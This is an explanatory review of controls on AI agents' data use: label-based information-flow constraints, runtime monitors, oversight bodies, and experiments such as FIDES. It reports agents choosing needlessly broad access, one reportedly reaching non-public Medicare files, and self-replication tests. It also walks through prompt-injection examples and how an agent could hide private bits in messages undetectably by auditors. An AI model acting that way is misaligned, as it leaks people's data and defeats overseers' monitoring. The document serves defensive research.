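# Keeping AI systems' use of data within human limits: built-in constraints, continuous monitoring and oversight bodies compared

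## The problem and the three proposed responses

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A tool call is a request that an agent makes to a program or service, such as a request to read a file or send an email. Organisations and individuals now let agents work on payroll tables, patient records and private mail. In doing that work, agents make decisions that people used to make: which data to look for, open, combine and keep, and whom to send it to. Researchers have proposed three ways of keeping those decisions within human limits. Engineers can build the limits into the system, so that a forbidden transfer fails whatever the model decides. Software and staff can monitor the data flows while the system runs. An oversight body can inspect the system, stop it, and rewrite the rules as the technology changes.

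### A report from approved records

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an ordinary office task in which someone asks an AI agent to prepare a report from approved records, get the draft reviewed and deliver the result to a designated recipient. The request specifies the goal but leaves most of the steps to the agent. While looking for the records, the agent may come across a larger dataset that looks useful. It can analyse the material locally or call a hosted service, which then receives any data the agent sends. It passes the draft to a second agent for review, then sends the report outside the organisation.

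Each step needs its own permission, so the right to read a document need not include the right to transmit it. Permission can also change before a step is carried out. For example, a manager can withdraw approval for a message while it is waiting in a queue.

All of this is autonomous data use, meaning that an AI system collects, opens, combines, keeps or shares data without a person deciding each step. The agent collects data by searching for records and accesses it by opening the records. It uses the data by joining and summarising the records, and retains data by saving notes to its memory. It shares data at least three times in this task, with the hosted service, the reviewer and the final recipient.

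The person who reads the finished report sees very little of this. With a chatbot, a filter on the final answer could catch most disclosures. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, that an agent can also leak data through the queries it writes, the text it passes to tools, the notes it stores and the messages it sends to other agents. A note saved in one user's session can surface in another user's. As agents become more autonomous, more data stores need protection and the user can observe a smaller part of what the agents do.

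The standard advice from computer security is least privilege: give a program only the access its task needs. For conventional software the code largely settles what that is. For an agent it depends on the plan. Suppose one plan processes the approved records locally, while another retrieves the larger dataset and sends it to the hosted service, and both produce an adequate report. An administrator who looks only at the second plan may find that it really does need every permission on its list, and grant them all. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Write $\Pi_q(g)$ for the plans that reach goal $g$ at quality $q$ or better, $A(\pi)$ for the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and $G$ for the permissions the agent already holds. The agent should look for

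$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

and ask for more access only when its search turns up no such plan.

An outsider can try to influence that choice through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent mistakes it for instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening model to approve the candidate. In the report task, a trusted directory might list Alice as the permitted recipient while a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, and the model receives both as text. Databases have a reliable defence against SQL injection, the older attack, because database software can keep commands apart from data. A language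 model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, with no inherent line between instructions and data, and David C expects that developers may never fully fix the vulnerability.

### Hatta's seven problems

Masayuki Hatta's eight-page paper *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (2025) brought the three responses together as an answer to autonomous data use. It appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means AI with human-like ability across many domains. Hatta uses a narrower definition from the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers. Under that definition, AGI is a system capable of self-replication or of recursive self-improvement, which means improving itself, including its ability to improve. The paper then lists seven problems that such systems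 would pose for data governance.

1. An AGI may work out for itself what data it needs and how to get it, bypassing consent procedures designed for human collectors. It might even reconstruct protected data from the parameters of other models.
2. It may keep or discard data by its own optimisation criteria and not by principles that people established.
3. AGIs may exchange data directly, at speeds and in formats that people cannot follow.
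4. A system that improves itself also changes how it processes data, which can defeat the usual methods of tracing where data came from. It may also widen the access it started with.
5. Existing law does not settle who owns the data and insights that such a system generates.
6. Copies of a self-replicating system could spread across jurisdictions, perhaps towards those with the laxest rules.
7. Rules written early may go out of date faster than human organisations can revise them.

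These are forecasts, which Hatta supports mostly with earlier conceptual work, plus one experiment showing that language models can output memorised training text. How far they already apply varies by problem.

The first three don't require self-improvement, only a model with tools, a memory and some freedom of action. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow-access tools and three broad-access tools, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to test whether the model would try again or switch to broader access. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while a sufficient narrow one was still available. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude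 4.6 Sonnet, so no single figure describes agents in general. Errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 cases, but used one in 35 cases after trying two narrow tools. None of these models was under attack, and *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of how agents use packaged skills, likewise found excess access across frontier model families under ordinary conditions.

An agent's behaviour with simulated tools may not predict its behaviour on live systems, but there are also reports from live systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that an agent had reached non-public files, and *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported unexpected use of public ones.

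Problems four and six do depend on the AGI definition, and present systems meet it only in part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites figures on self-improvement from the AI company Anthropic. By May 2026, AI systems were writing more than 80% of the company's approved code, and the share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. People still direct the process, which fits the description in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) of weak, non-autonomous improvement loops that are arguably already running.

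The evidence on self-replication is more mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that current models copied themselves in tests against simple targets. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighed two conflicting studies from 2025 and noted that neither had shown sustained replication without human help against realistic obstacles. Hatta's definition is therefore a poor trigger for governance. An organisation that waited for a system to meet it would have missed the point when agents began choosing their own data.

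Hatta closes with five recommendations: built-in constraints and values alignment, continuous monitoring, dynamic governance structures, international coordination, and multi-stakeholder governance. The last two mostly concern who takes part in oversight and how far its authority extends, so they are more about the design of oversight bodies than a separate kind of control. Hatta gives no mechanism for any of the five, tests none of them, and leaves the technical and institutional designs to later research.

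The list also contains an unresolved tension. Hatta suggests under the seventh problem that external monitoring may prove inadequate for rapidly self-improving systems, and that constraints must therefore be built into the architecture. But the fourth problem is that a self-improving system may get better at circumventing constraints. Each response is partly meant to compensate for the weakness of another, and the paper does not address the empirical question of whether it can.

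### When each response acts, and what it needs

A built-in constraint is a technical limit that blocks a data access or transfer before it happens, whatever the model decides. Software outside the model enforces it, such as a database that returns only the approved rows or a mail server that accepts only one recipient. The people who set it up need to know in advance which data and recipients are legitimate, and what each tool call will do. The second requirement is easy to underestimate. In one version of the report task, the user's policy correctly permits sending the summary only to Alice, but the system turns it into a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the recipient. The mail server accepts the credential as valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

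Simple constraints also ignore what an agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) observes that an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak data, and that ordinary access control cannot tell harmless uses of these two permissions together from harmful ones. Information-flow control attempts to close this gap by labelling data and blocking any transfer that the labels forbid.

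Hatta's first recommendation joins constraints of this kind to values alignment, the effort to make a system's goals match human ones, but the two behave very differently when something goes wrong. An instruction-level limit, a rule that developers give the model in training or in its prompt, holds only if the model follows it. Yang and colleagues tried several such limits, including a security notice in the prompt that told models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating. The notice helped, but less so once the narrow tools had failed. General safety training did not reliably carry over to tool choice. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, while the same model's use of needlessly broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at the problem greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's use of such tools, but the model still chose them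 in 27% of tasks.

Instruction-level limits are still useful because they can cover situations for which nobody wrote a rule, such as a disclosure that the permissions allow but the context makes inappropriate. But they only make violations less likely, and prompt injection works directly against them. Checks that run inside the agent's own program have a related weakness, since an agent that can write code could in principle use it to bypass them. So "built-in" has to mean enforced from outside the model, which Hatta's phrase about embedding principles in AGI architectures does not specify.

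A runtime monitor is a program or a second model that watches the agent's actions as they happen and can flag, alter or block them. Its main advantage is that it can take account of earlier actions. Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of an agent's steps its execution path, and argue that many violations exist only in the sequence, not in any single step. For example, reading a confidential record and emailing a partner are each fine, but doing one after the other may be a leak. Their paper is a conceptual framework with no experiments, but the point about sequences doesn't depend on experimental evidence.

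It also shows that a monitor may need to follow more than one agent. In the bank example, an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each stays within its permissions, so only a monitor that follows both could spot the breach. A monitor also needs some picture of normal behaviour, so David C recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, including failed calls that may reveal an attacker's early attempts.

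Monitors and constraints overlap. A monitor that must clear every call before it goes through prevents violations much as a constraint does, while one that reads the log afterwards can only help people notice violations sooner. Asking a person to approve each sensitive action is a version of the first approach, but a busy fleet of agents produces more requests than anyone can read properly. The general idea of continuous monitoring predates Hatta's paper. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) proposed "continuous assurance", in which automated tests check an AI system against its governance requirements throughout its life. Those tests mostly concerned the quality of a system's outputs, such as whether error rates differ between demographic groups, so monitoring what an agent reads and passes on goes a step further.

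An oversight body is a group of people, inside or outside the organisation, with authority to inspect a system, order changes or stop it. It acts mostly after one use of data and before the next. Governance is dynamic when the body also revises its rules and powers as the systems and the evidence change. This might matter because the data governance duties in the EU's AI Act apply largely before a system goes into service, whereas an agent may gather much of the data that shapes its behaviour afterwards (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). An oversight body can also judge matters that software handles badly, such as purpose limitation, the data protection rule that personal data may be used only for the stated purpose or a compatible one.

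An oversight body needs records above all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model charter for a governance council. The charter calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct any sampled action, with a suggested time limit of one hour. It also calls for a review of the charter every year and whenever the legal regime changes. Such a council will not stop the email to Bob, but it might learn from the logs that agents keep sending drafts to the hosted service and have the engineers block the service by the following week.

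### Yardsticks and evidence

The three responses can be compared on five measures. The most obvious is how many violations a response prevents. Experimenters usually report this as a leak rate, the share of sensitive items or test runs in which data reached someone not entitled to it. A low leak rate can make a system look safer than it is, because an agent may finish a run without a violation while holding broad access that it happened not to use. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that occurred.

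The legitimate work lost has to be weighed against this. Lahjouji and Colaco remark that an agent that returns nothing leaks nothing. A mail server that refused all outgoing messages would protect the records perfectly, but the report would never arrive. The loss includes tasks the agent cannot finish, permitted actions that a control wrongly refuses, and the time people spend on approvals.

Detection delay is the time between a violation and the moment someone who can act on it recognises it. An alert that sits unread in an inbox does not end the delay.

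Coverage is the range of stages and channels that a response reaches. Testing the parts of a system separately can miss leaks that run across them. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a value that an agent reads from a database, writes to memory and later forwards to another agent. A system could pass a database test, a memory test and a prompt injection test and still leak the value along that route. They found no benchmark that drives an agent across all its data stores and channels under one stated privacy policy, so every coverage figure so far is partial.

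The last measure is whether anyone can undo the harm. A shop can refund a mistaken purchase. Revoking an agent's access stops future reads, but it does not recall information already delivered, and Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in their survey that deletes data an agent has written to its memory or to a search index. This makes delay more harmful. A monitor that notices an irreversible leak an hour later has not protected the data, though it can still help by limiting the spread and warning the people affected.

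No kind of study measures all five. Theory can establish what a constraint or monitor guarantees, and what no design can guarantee, if its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in a real office. Controlled experiments measure leak rates and lost work on the same tasks with and without a control. This is the cleanest comparison available, though the researchers choose the tasks and attacks. Field measurements and surveys show what organisations have installed and what it costs them, but seldom what would have happened otherwise, and survey respondents may describe themselves too favourably.

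Incident reports are the best source on how long violations took to detect and whether anyone repaired the damage. They cannot be used to calculate how often violations occur, because nobody counts the uneventful runs and undetected violations are never reported. Legal analysis establishes what an oversight body may demand, which can differ greatly from what it does. The dated decisions of existing bodies show what they do, though many of these decisions concern systems that did not choose their own data.

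## What theory says constraints and monitors can guarantee

The theory of data-flow constraints is about fifty years older than AI agents. It began with military and government computers shared by people with different clearances. Its main results apply to any program that handles the files, including a language model.

### Labels and how they combine

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave every program a clearance level and every file a classification level, and attached need-to-know categories to both. A program may access a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and its categories include all of the file's. A state of the computer is secure if every current access meets this condition. Their Basic Security Theorem shows that a computer stays secure if it starts in a secure state, keeps its labels fixed and adds only accesses that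 meet the condition. The proof is by induction, because adding only permitted accesses to a secure state produces another secure state.

This guarantee depends heavily on what counts as secure. Bell and LaPadula also proved a revised version in which the system may lower a file's classification while it runs. Someone could then reclassify every secret as public, and each state would still count as secure. In a comment whose abstract Softpanorama reproduces, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory objected more broadly that one can prove the theorem for models that are obviously not secure. Bell and LaPadula themselves noticed that a program with permission to append to a file could add material more secret than the file's label, which a program with a lower clearance could then read.

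Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, started from the content instead. Most access control governs who can open a file and ignores where the information goes afterwards. Denning's model gives each piece of data a security class, which is its label. It has a flow relation, written $A \to B$, which means that information in class $A$ may flow into class $B$. It also has a combining operation, written $\oplus$, which gives the class of anything computed from two sources. If a program computes a value from sources with classes $A_1, \dots, A_n$, it may put the result in a place with class $B$ only if

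$$A_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus A_n \to B.$$

Denning showed that, under a few mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice. Any two classes have a single least restrictive class into which both can flow, called their join, and a single most restrictive class that can flow into both. The assumptions mostly come from consistency. For example, if a program may copy $a$ to $b$ and then $b$ to $c$, it should also be allowed to copy $a$ straight to $c$. As a result, a series of steps is safe whenever each step is safe, so software can check transfers one at a time.

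For an agent that handles office documents, a convenient label is the list of people who may read each document. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, a design for tracking labels through an agent's command line, give the standard example. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of the two could contain something from either, so its readers must be entitled to both:

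$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}.$$

With labels of this kind, the join is the intersection of the lists, and a shorter list is a more restrictive label. When the agent tries to send the summary, software outside the model checks that every recipient is on the resulting list and blocks the message if anyone is not. An email to B and C goes through, but one to B and D is blocked, even though D was allowed to read the whole of the second document.

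The check uses only the label and the recipients. Paraphrasing the documents, translating them or encoding them as a string of numbers doesn't change the result, because the label stays with whatever the agent derives from them. This also makes the method appealing against prompt injection. A planted instruction may lead the agent to try to email D, but the check still blocks the email because D isn't on the list.

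### Label creep and declassification

It is difficult to decide what the summary derives from, because software outside a language model cannot determine which of the documents in the model's context influenced a given sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Suppose the agent now opens a third document, which only C and E can read, to check a date, and then a fourth, which only A and B can read.

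| Document opened | Its permitted readers | Who may now receive the summary |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Second | B, C, D | B, C |
| Third | C, E | C |
| Fourth | A, B | Nobody |

B loses access to the summary at the third document even if the date never appears in the text. This is label creep, in which restrictive labels build up as data is combined until they block useful work. An intersection never adds names, so the list can only get shorter as the session goes on. Denning described systems from the 1970s with the same problem, which never lowered the class of a file even when new content had completely replaced the old.

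Saved files spread the problem to later sessions. In the design by Kim and colleagues, a file keeps its label, and any later command that opens the file inherits the restrictions. Otherwise, an agent could remove a label by saving a note and reading it back. But several of the design's approximations add restrictions that the data may not need. It counts a file as read once a program opens it, even if the program never looks at the contents. It also applies one combined label to everything a command produces, including a file that the command finished writing before it opened the sensitive input. Experiments are needed to show how much work this prevents in practice.

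One remedy is to apply least privilege to plans, as Zhou and Zhang suggest, and choose a plan that never opens the third document. The other is declassification, an authorised decision to relax a label so that data may be shared more widely. Many systems would be useless without it. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, point out that a company may need to publish the average of a secret list of salaries, and that even a failed login reveals that the password isn't the one the user typed.

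A permitted release can give away more than anyone intended. Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for release by what information goes out, who releases it, where in the system this happens and when. They show how a rule that covers only one of these can fail. Suppose a shop releases at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can ask for different ones each time and soon have the whole number. Averages have the same weakness. Someone who learns the average salary of ten people, and then of nine of them, can work out the tenth person's salary exactly.

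Who should have the authority to release the summary? Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for systems whose users do not all trust one another, and let users declassify information without going through a central authority. In the example above, suppose that the agent has opened only the first two documents and that D needs the summary. The owner of the first document can add D to its readers, which gives

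$$\{A,B,C,D\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C,D\}.$$

The owner of the second document has nothing to decide, because D was already entitled to read it. If the summary were going to A instead, the second owner would have to decide and the first would not. These decisions work well when the owner can inspect the summary, but less well when an owner gets forty requests a day. Kim and colleagues warn that people who face frequent prompts start to approve them blindly.

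The agent is a poor choice for this role, since anyone who can manipulate the agent could also manipulate the release. A release that an attacker cannot influence is called robust declassification. Kim and colleagues approximate it with a second label that records whether data came from a trusted source. One of their example policies lets an agent send confidential data to an outside address if it has read only trusted data so far. Once the agent has read an untrusted web page, the recipient must be on the list or the user must approve the transfer.

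This policy blocks attackers but does little about an agent's own bad judgement. The models that Yang and colleagues tested chose needlessly broad tools when nobody was attacking them. An agent like that could overshare data without triggering the check if it worked only with trusted files. An organisation equally worried about attackers and autonomous data use would need to apply the reader list in every case and accept more requests for approval.

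### What a monitor can decide from one run

Using a runtime monitor to avoid label creep runs into a basic obstacle, however good the monitor is. The idea is that the monitor would watch what the agent does and step in only when information really leaks, instead of assuming that every document influenced the summary.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before a step that would break the policy. One of his examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this rule using only information from the run so far. It records whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stops the program at its next attempt to send.

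Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. Whether a run violates a safety property depends on that run alone, and each violation occurs at a definite step that no later step can undo. Many useful rules for agents are safety properties, such as a ban on emailing a partner after opening a confidential record, which is the sort of pattern Kaptein and colleagues want monitors to catch. A monitor that sees every step can enforce this ban with certainty.

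"No information leaks" is not a safety property. To see why, take a program that holds one secret bit and prints one bit, and write each possible run as a pair (secret, output). Suppose that all four runs can happen:

$$(0,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (1,0),\quad (1,1).$$

Someone who sees the harmless program output 1 cannot rule out either value of the secret. A second, leaky program prints its secret, so its only possible runs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and anyone who sees its output knows the secret. Both of these runs are also runs of the harmless program. A monitor that judges each run by itself and accepts everything the harmless program does must therefore also accept everything the leaky program does.

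*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) turned this observation into a general theory. It calls an ordinary rule about runs a trace property and defines it as a set $P$ of acceptable runs. A system with the set of possible runs $T$ satisfies the rule if $T \subseteq P$. A hyperproperty is a set $\mathbf{H}$ of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of runs, and the system satisfies it if $T \in \mathbf{H}$. Confidentiality rules generally have to be stated as hyperproperties. The best known is noninterference, which requires that deleting everything users with high clearance did would not change what users with low clearance see. Checking this means comparing a run with another run that did not take place.

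The difference matters when developers change a system. If every run of a program obeys a trace property, removing some of its possible runs cannot break that property. Removing runs can break confidentiality, however: the leaky program above is the harmless one with two of its runs removed. An update that only makes an agent's behaviour more predictable, without adding any new action, could therefore still create a leak.

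Information can also flow when a program does not act. Denning's example is the instruction "if $a = 0$ then set $b$ to 0", where $b$ starts at some other value. Afterwards $b$ reveals whether $a$ was zero, even if the program never carried out the assignment. Similarly, an agent might email a clinic only when a patient's file contains a certain diagnosis. When no email arrives, the clinic can infer that the file does not contain the diagnosis, but a monitor that looks for transfers has none to detect.

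The controls themselves can leak information. Denning noted that a program could attempt forbidden operations in a pattern that encodes a secret, which its owner could then read from the record of refusals. The log of failed tool calls, used to detect attacks, therefore needs its own label. A label that changes during a run can also leak information. Suppose a certain fact determines whether the agent opens the document readable by C and E, and opening it stops B from receiving summaries. When the summaries stop, B can guess the fact.

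A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule of a kind it can check. Schneider notes that all monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a policy that guarantees there is no leak but is not equivalent to forbidding leaks. For example, the ban on sending after reading stops the agent from mailing out the payroll file, but also from telling a colleague that the meeting has moved to three o'clock.

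Denning describes a less drastic rule, from a system built at the research organisation MITRE, in which the program has a fixed class of its own. With reader lists, this would mean setting up a session for B and C at the start. The agent could open only documents that both may read, and could send messages only to those two. Nobody else would receive messages from the session, so nobody else could learn anything from a missing one. This stops information from leaking through things that do not happen, but it also bars the agent from every document that B or C may not read, even when it only needs to check a date.

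A monitor that guarantees no leaks and knows only the steps so far will therefore make some false refusals. A monitor with more information can avoid some of these. *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring*, by Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues, combines observation of a single run with an analysis of the program. Basin et al. (2012) describe work by Ligatti and others on monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as stop a program.

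Analysing the program is harder when a language model makes the decisions, because the model's parameters do not list the branches it might take. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) works around this by having the model write a complete plan, including branches, before any tool runs. A checker can then examine the plan like an ordinary program, but the agent cannot use what it finds along the way to revise the plan.

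### What the distribution of messages leaves open

If one run is not enough, an organisation could collect thousands of messages from an agent and compare them with what an honest agent would send. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, worked out how much such an audit can establish. In their setting, an assistant on someone's device can read private records and sends messages to another agent in the cloud. The auditor sees every message that leaves the device and knows how common each private state is, how the honest agent behaves, and the exact distribution of the messages sent, as if from unlimited data. The only thing the auditor doesn't know is which private record lay behind each message.

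The simplest case has one secret bit, $B$, and one message bit, $J$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. We can compare an agent that picks $J$ by tossing a coin with one that copies $B$ into $J$.

| Secret $B$ | Message $J$ | Probability if independent | Probability if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An auditor who sees only $J$ sees a fair coin in both cases. To measure the leak, Pandey and colleagues use mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing the message reduces uncertainty about the secret:

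$$I(B;J) = H(B) - H(B \mid J).$$

Here $H(B)$ is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand, which is one bit for a fair coin, and $H(B \mid J)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing $J$. If $B$ and $J$ are independent, all of the uncertainty remains and the leak is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. If they are equal, none remains and the leak is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If $J$ matches $B$ three-quarters of the time, whichever value $B$ has, the leak is about 0.19 bits and $J$ still looks like a fair coin. Collecting more messages would not help, because the uncertainty does not come from a small sample.

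The general result has the same form. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of private states and $\beta$ the distribution of messages. The leaks compatible with what the auditor sees fill the whole interval

$$[0,\; G(\mu,\beta)],$$

where $G(\mu,\beta)$ is the largest mutual information that any pairing of the two distributions allows. The proof is short. Every way of matching states to messages that respects both distributions corresponds to some possible agent. Independent matching gives a leak of zero, the most informative matching gives $G$, and mixtures of the two give everything in between. The auditor can pin down the leak only in the trivial cases where the private state or the message never varies.

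An agent can leak private data without doing its job any worse. Pandey and colleagues consider two agents that read incident reports and send each one along one of 16 routes, adding a spare bit to the message. The honest agent fills the spare bit at random, while the other copies a private bit from the report. Both route every incident correctly. The honest agent's messages reveal four bits about the report, the number needed to name one of 16 routes, and the leaking agent's reveal five. Watching what the receiver does with the messages doesn't help an auditor tell the two agents apart, and neither does knowing the correct route for every incident.

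The result is a worst case because it covers every mathematically possible agent. It doesn't show how often real agents hide data this way. Pandey and colleagues also built agents that do, but their detection rates belong with the experiments on monitoring. The two-bit example also requires a fresh secret for each message. If $B$ were a permanent fact about the user, the copying agent would send the same bit every time and the auditor would soon notice. An agent could still leak such a fact by encoding it in one message and behaving honestly in the rest.

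The auditor could tell the two agents apart with a trusted record of the secret behind each message. A single pair of secret and message allows 75% accuracy, and the chance that an independent agent would match ten pairs in a row is 1 in 1,024. Organisations therefore have good reason to log which records an agent had open when it wrote each message, since a log of network traffic alone does not contain that link. But this exposes the private data to the auditor, and if the sender and receiver share a secret key, they can scramble the bit so that even the paired record does not reveal the leak.

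Narrowing the channel avoids both problems. A message that can take only $K$ values carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so an agent that can reply only with one of 16 route codes can reveal at most four bits. If it always gives the correct route, its reply reveals nothing about the rest of the report beyond what the route implies. An agent could leak other information by deliberately choosing wrong routes, but Pandey and colleagues prove a limit on this too. For a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the correct route is, the extra leak per message, in bits, is at most twice the error rate, even if the agents share a key. With 1% of incidents misrouted, the limit is 0.02 bits per message.

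This built-in constraint provides a guarantee that a monitor could not, and it holds whatever the model does. It suits exchanges that need only a few fixed responses, such as a reviewing agent answering "approve" or "return", but the draft report itself can't be chosen from a short list.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the guarantee for agents in its strongest form. If a checker outside the model is correct and deterministic, and every action must pass through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. This is true almost by definition, but the conditions are hard to meet. Bell and LaPadula had already warned in 1973 that their theorem does not apply unless the system makes its rule inviolable.

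First, the labels have to be right. If someone adds E to the first document's reader list by mistake, the software will apply the list as written and let E receive a summary based only on that document. Kim and colleagues give a default label to any file that lacks one, and a single label to everything from the same web host, although a host such as GitHub carries material from many people.

A label based on where a document came from is much harder to change through the document's text than one a language model chooses by reading it. Bhattarai and Vu argue against relying on content alone in a similar task, telling instructions from data, because an attacker can forge any distinction made that way. Their proof is only a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it begins by classing every such method as a forgeable heuristic. Their advice not to rely on content alone is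 still sound.

The tools must also be trustworthy. A search tool that is described as running locally but forwards its queries to a hosted service sends data somewhere the reader list does not cover. Girrens and Wang's design allows for malicious tools, but it depends on trusting the people who set each tool's policy and match its name to the actual software. A cautious organisation would treat whoever operates a tool as another recipient of the data.

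Every path out of the system needs a check, including actions that seem only to read data. An agent fetching a web page can leak confidential text by putting it in the address it requests, so Kim and colleagues check every web request as a possible release. The proofs usually exclude some other paths. Denning excluded covert channels, such as a program signaling by changing how busy the computer is, and Girrens and Wang exclude side channels below the software they trust.

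Finally, the policy in the software has to be the one people intended. In the report task, the mail credential was unrestricted, which did not match the user's policy. A checker enforcing that credential would have let the message to Bob through, and every theorem about the checker would still have been true.

Even when all of this holds, a permitted use may be a bad one. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, meaning that no forbidden action takes place, from overall safety. Their example is someone who is allowed to send email and sends harmful content. With personal data, the problem is often the purpose it is used for. Suppose the first document in the earlier example contains sickness records, which B uses to arrange sick pay, and the second contains performance reviews. An agent combines them into a ranking of candidates for promotion and sends it to B. Every check passes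 because B is on both lists, even though the staff gave their medical details for a different purpose.

Engineers can make the labels more detailed. Denning's classes can represent kinds of information, such as medical, financial and criminal records, and can treat a combination differently from its parts. A list of names and a list of salaries could each be fairly open, while a list matching names to salaries is not. A label could also include why the organisation collected the data. But before software can check these things, someone has to decide which combinations are objectionable and whether choosing whom to promote is a compatible use of data collected to arrange sick pay.

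## Experiments on constraints built into the system

Theory does not establish how much useful work an agent can finish under label checks. Since 2025 researchers have measured this by giving agents office tasks, planting instructions in the material they read, and counting successful attacks and completed tasks. Most of the designs they tested prevent the model that plans the work from reading text that outsiders could have written.

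### How FIDES carries out a task

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design from Microsoft. One example is a request to summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

1. The planning model receives the request, which counts as trusted, and a list of tools. It asks to read three emails.
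2. A program outside the model fetches the emails and attaches two labels to each part of the result. One label records whether the text is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it.
3. The program compares these labels with the label of the conversation so far. The conversation is trusted and the emails are not, so the program stores the email text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the result appear as usual.
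4. The planning model cannot summarise text it cannot see, so it passes the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The program stores the summary in a new variable, which inherits the labels of the emails.
5. The planning model asks to send the new variable to the colleague. The program fills in the text and checks the labels before it runs the tool.

The check in the last step can apply two rules. The trusted-action rule permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a conversation that contained nothing untrusted. Developers can also apply this rule to the address of a message's recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message body. The permitted-flow rule is the reader-list check from the theory of labels.

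An instruction planted in one of the emails can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return a blank one. But it can't add a recipient or start another tool call, because the planning model never reads it.

This works less well when the next step depends on what the emails contain, as in "if someone asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar". FIDES can handle such tasks in two ways. The quarantined model can give the planning model only a yes or no answer. An attacker might flip the answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit. Alternatively, the planning model can open the variable and read the emails. The whole conversation then becomes untrusted, which is label creep with trust in place of secrecy, and the trusted-action rule blocks consequential actions from that point on.

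CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates the two models more strictly. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into program code and never receives the tools' output. A quarantined model reads that output but cannot change the code. The system records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy that uses this record.

FIDES controls only the data that an agent sends, so an observer may still learn something by seeing which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because the alternative was essentially to ban agents from sending data once they had read any.

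### What the checks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. They paired each task with every planted instruction written for the same setting. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, with no label checks, carried out 152 of the planted instructions. With the checks on, neither that agent nor FIDES carried out any. With its variables but no checks, FIDES still carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable and continuing to act.

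FIDES with checks completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. Completion fell from 75.0% to 59.0% on office tasks, from 70.0% to 41.0% on travel tasks, from 98.8% to 52.5% on banking tasks, and from 93.3% to 47.6% on Slack tasks. The average across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. Adding only the checks to the ordinary agent lowered the average to 42%, so the variables prevented some of the loss.

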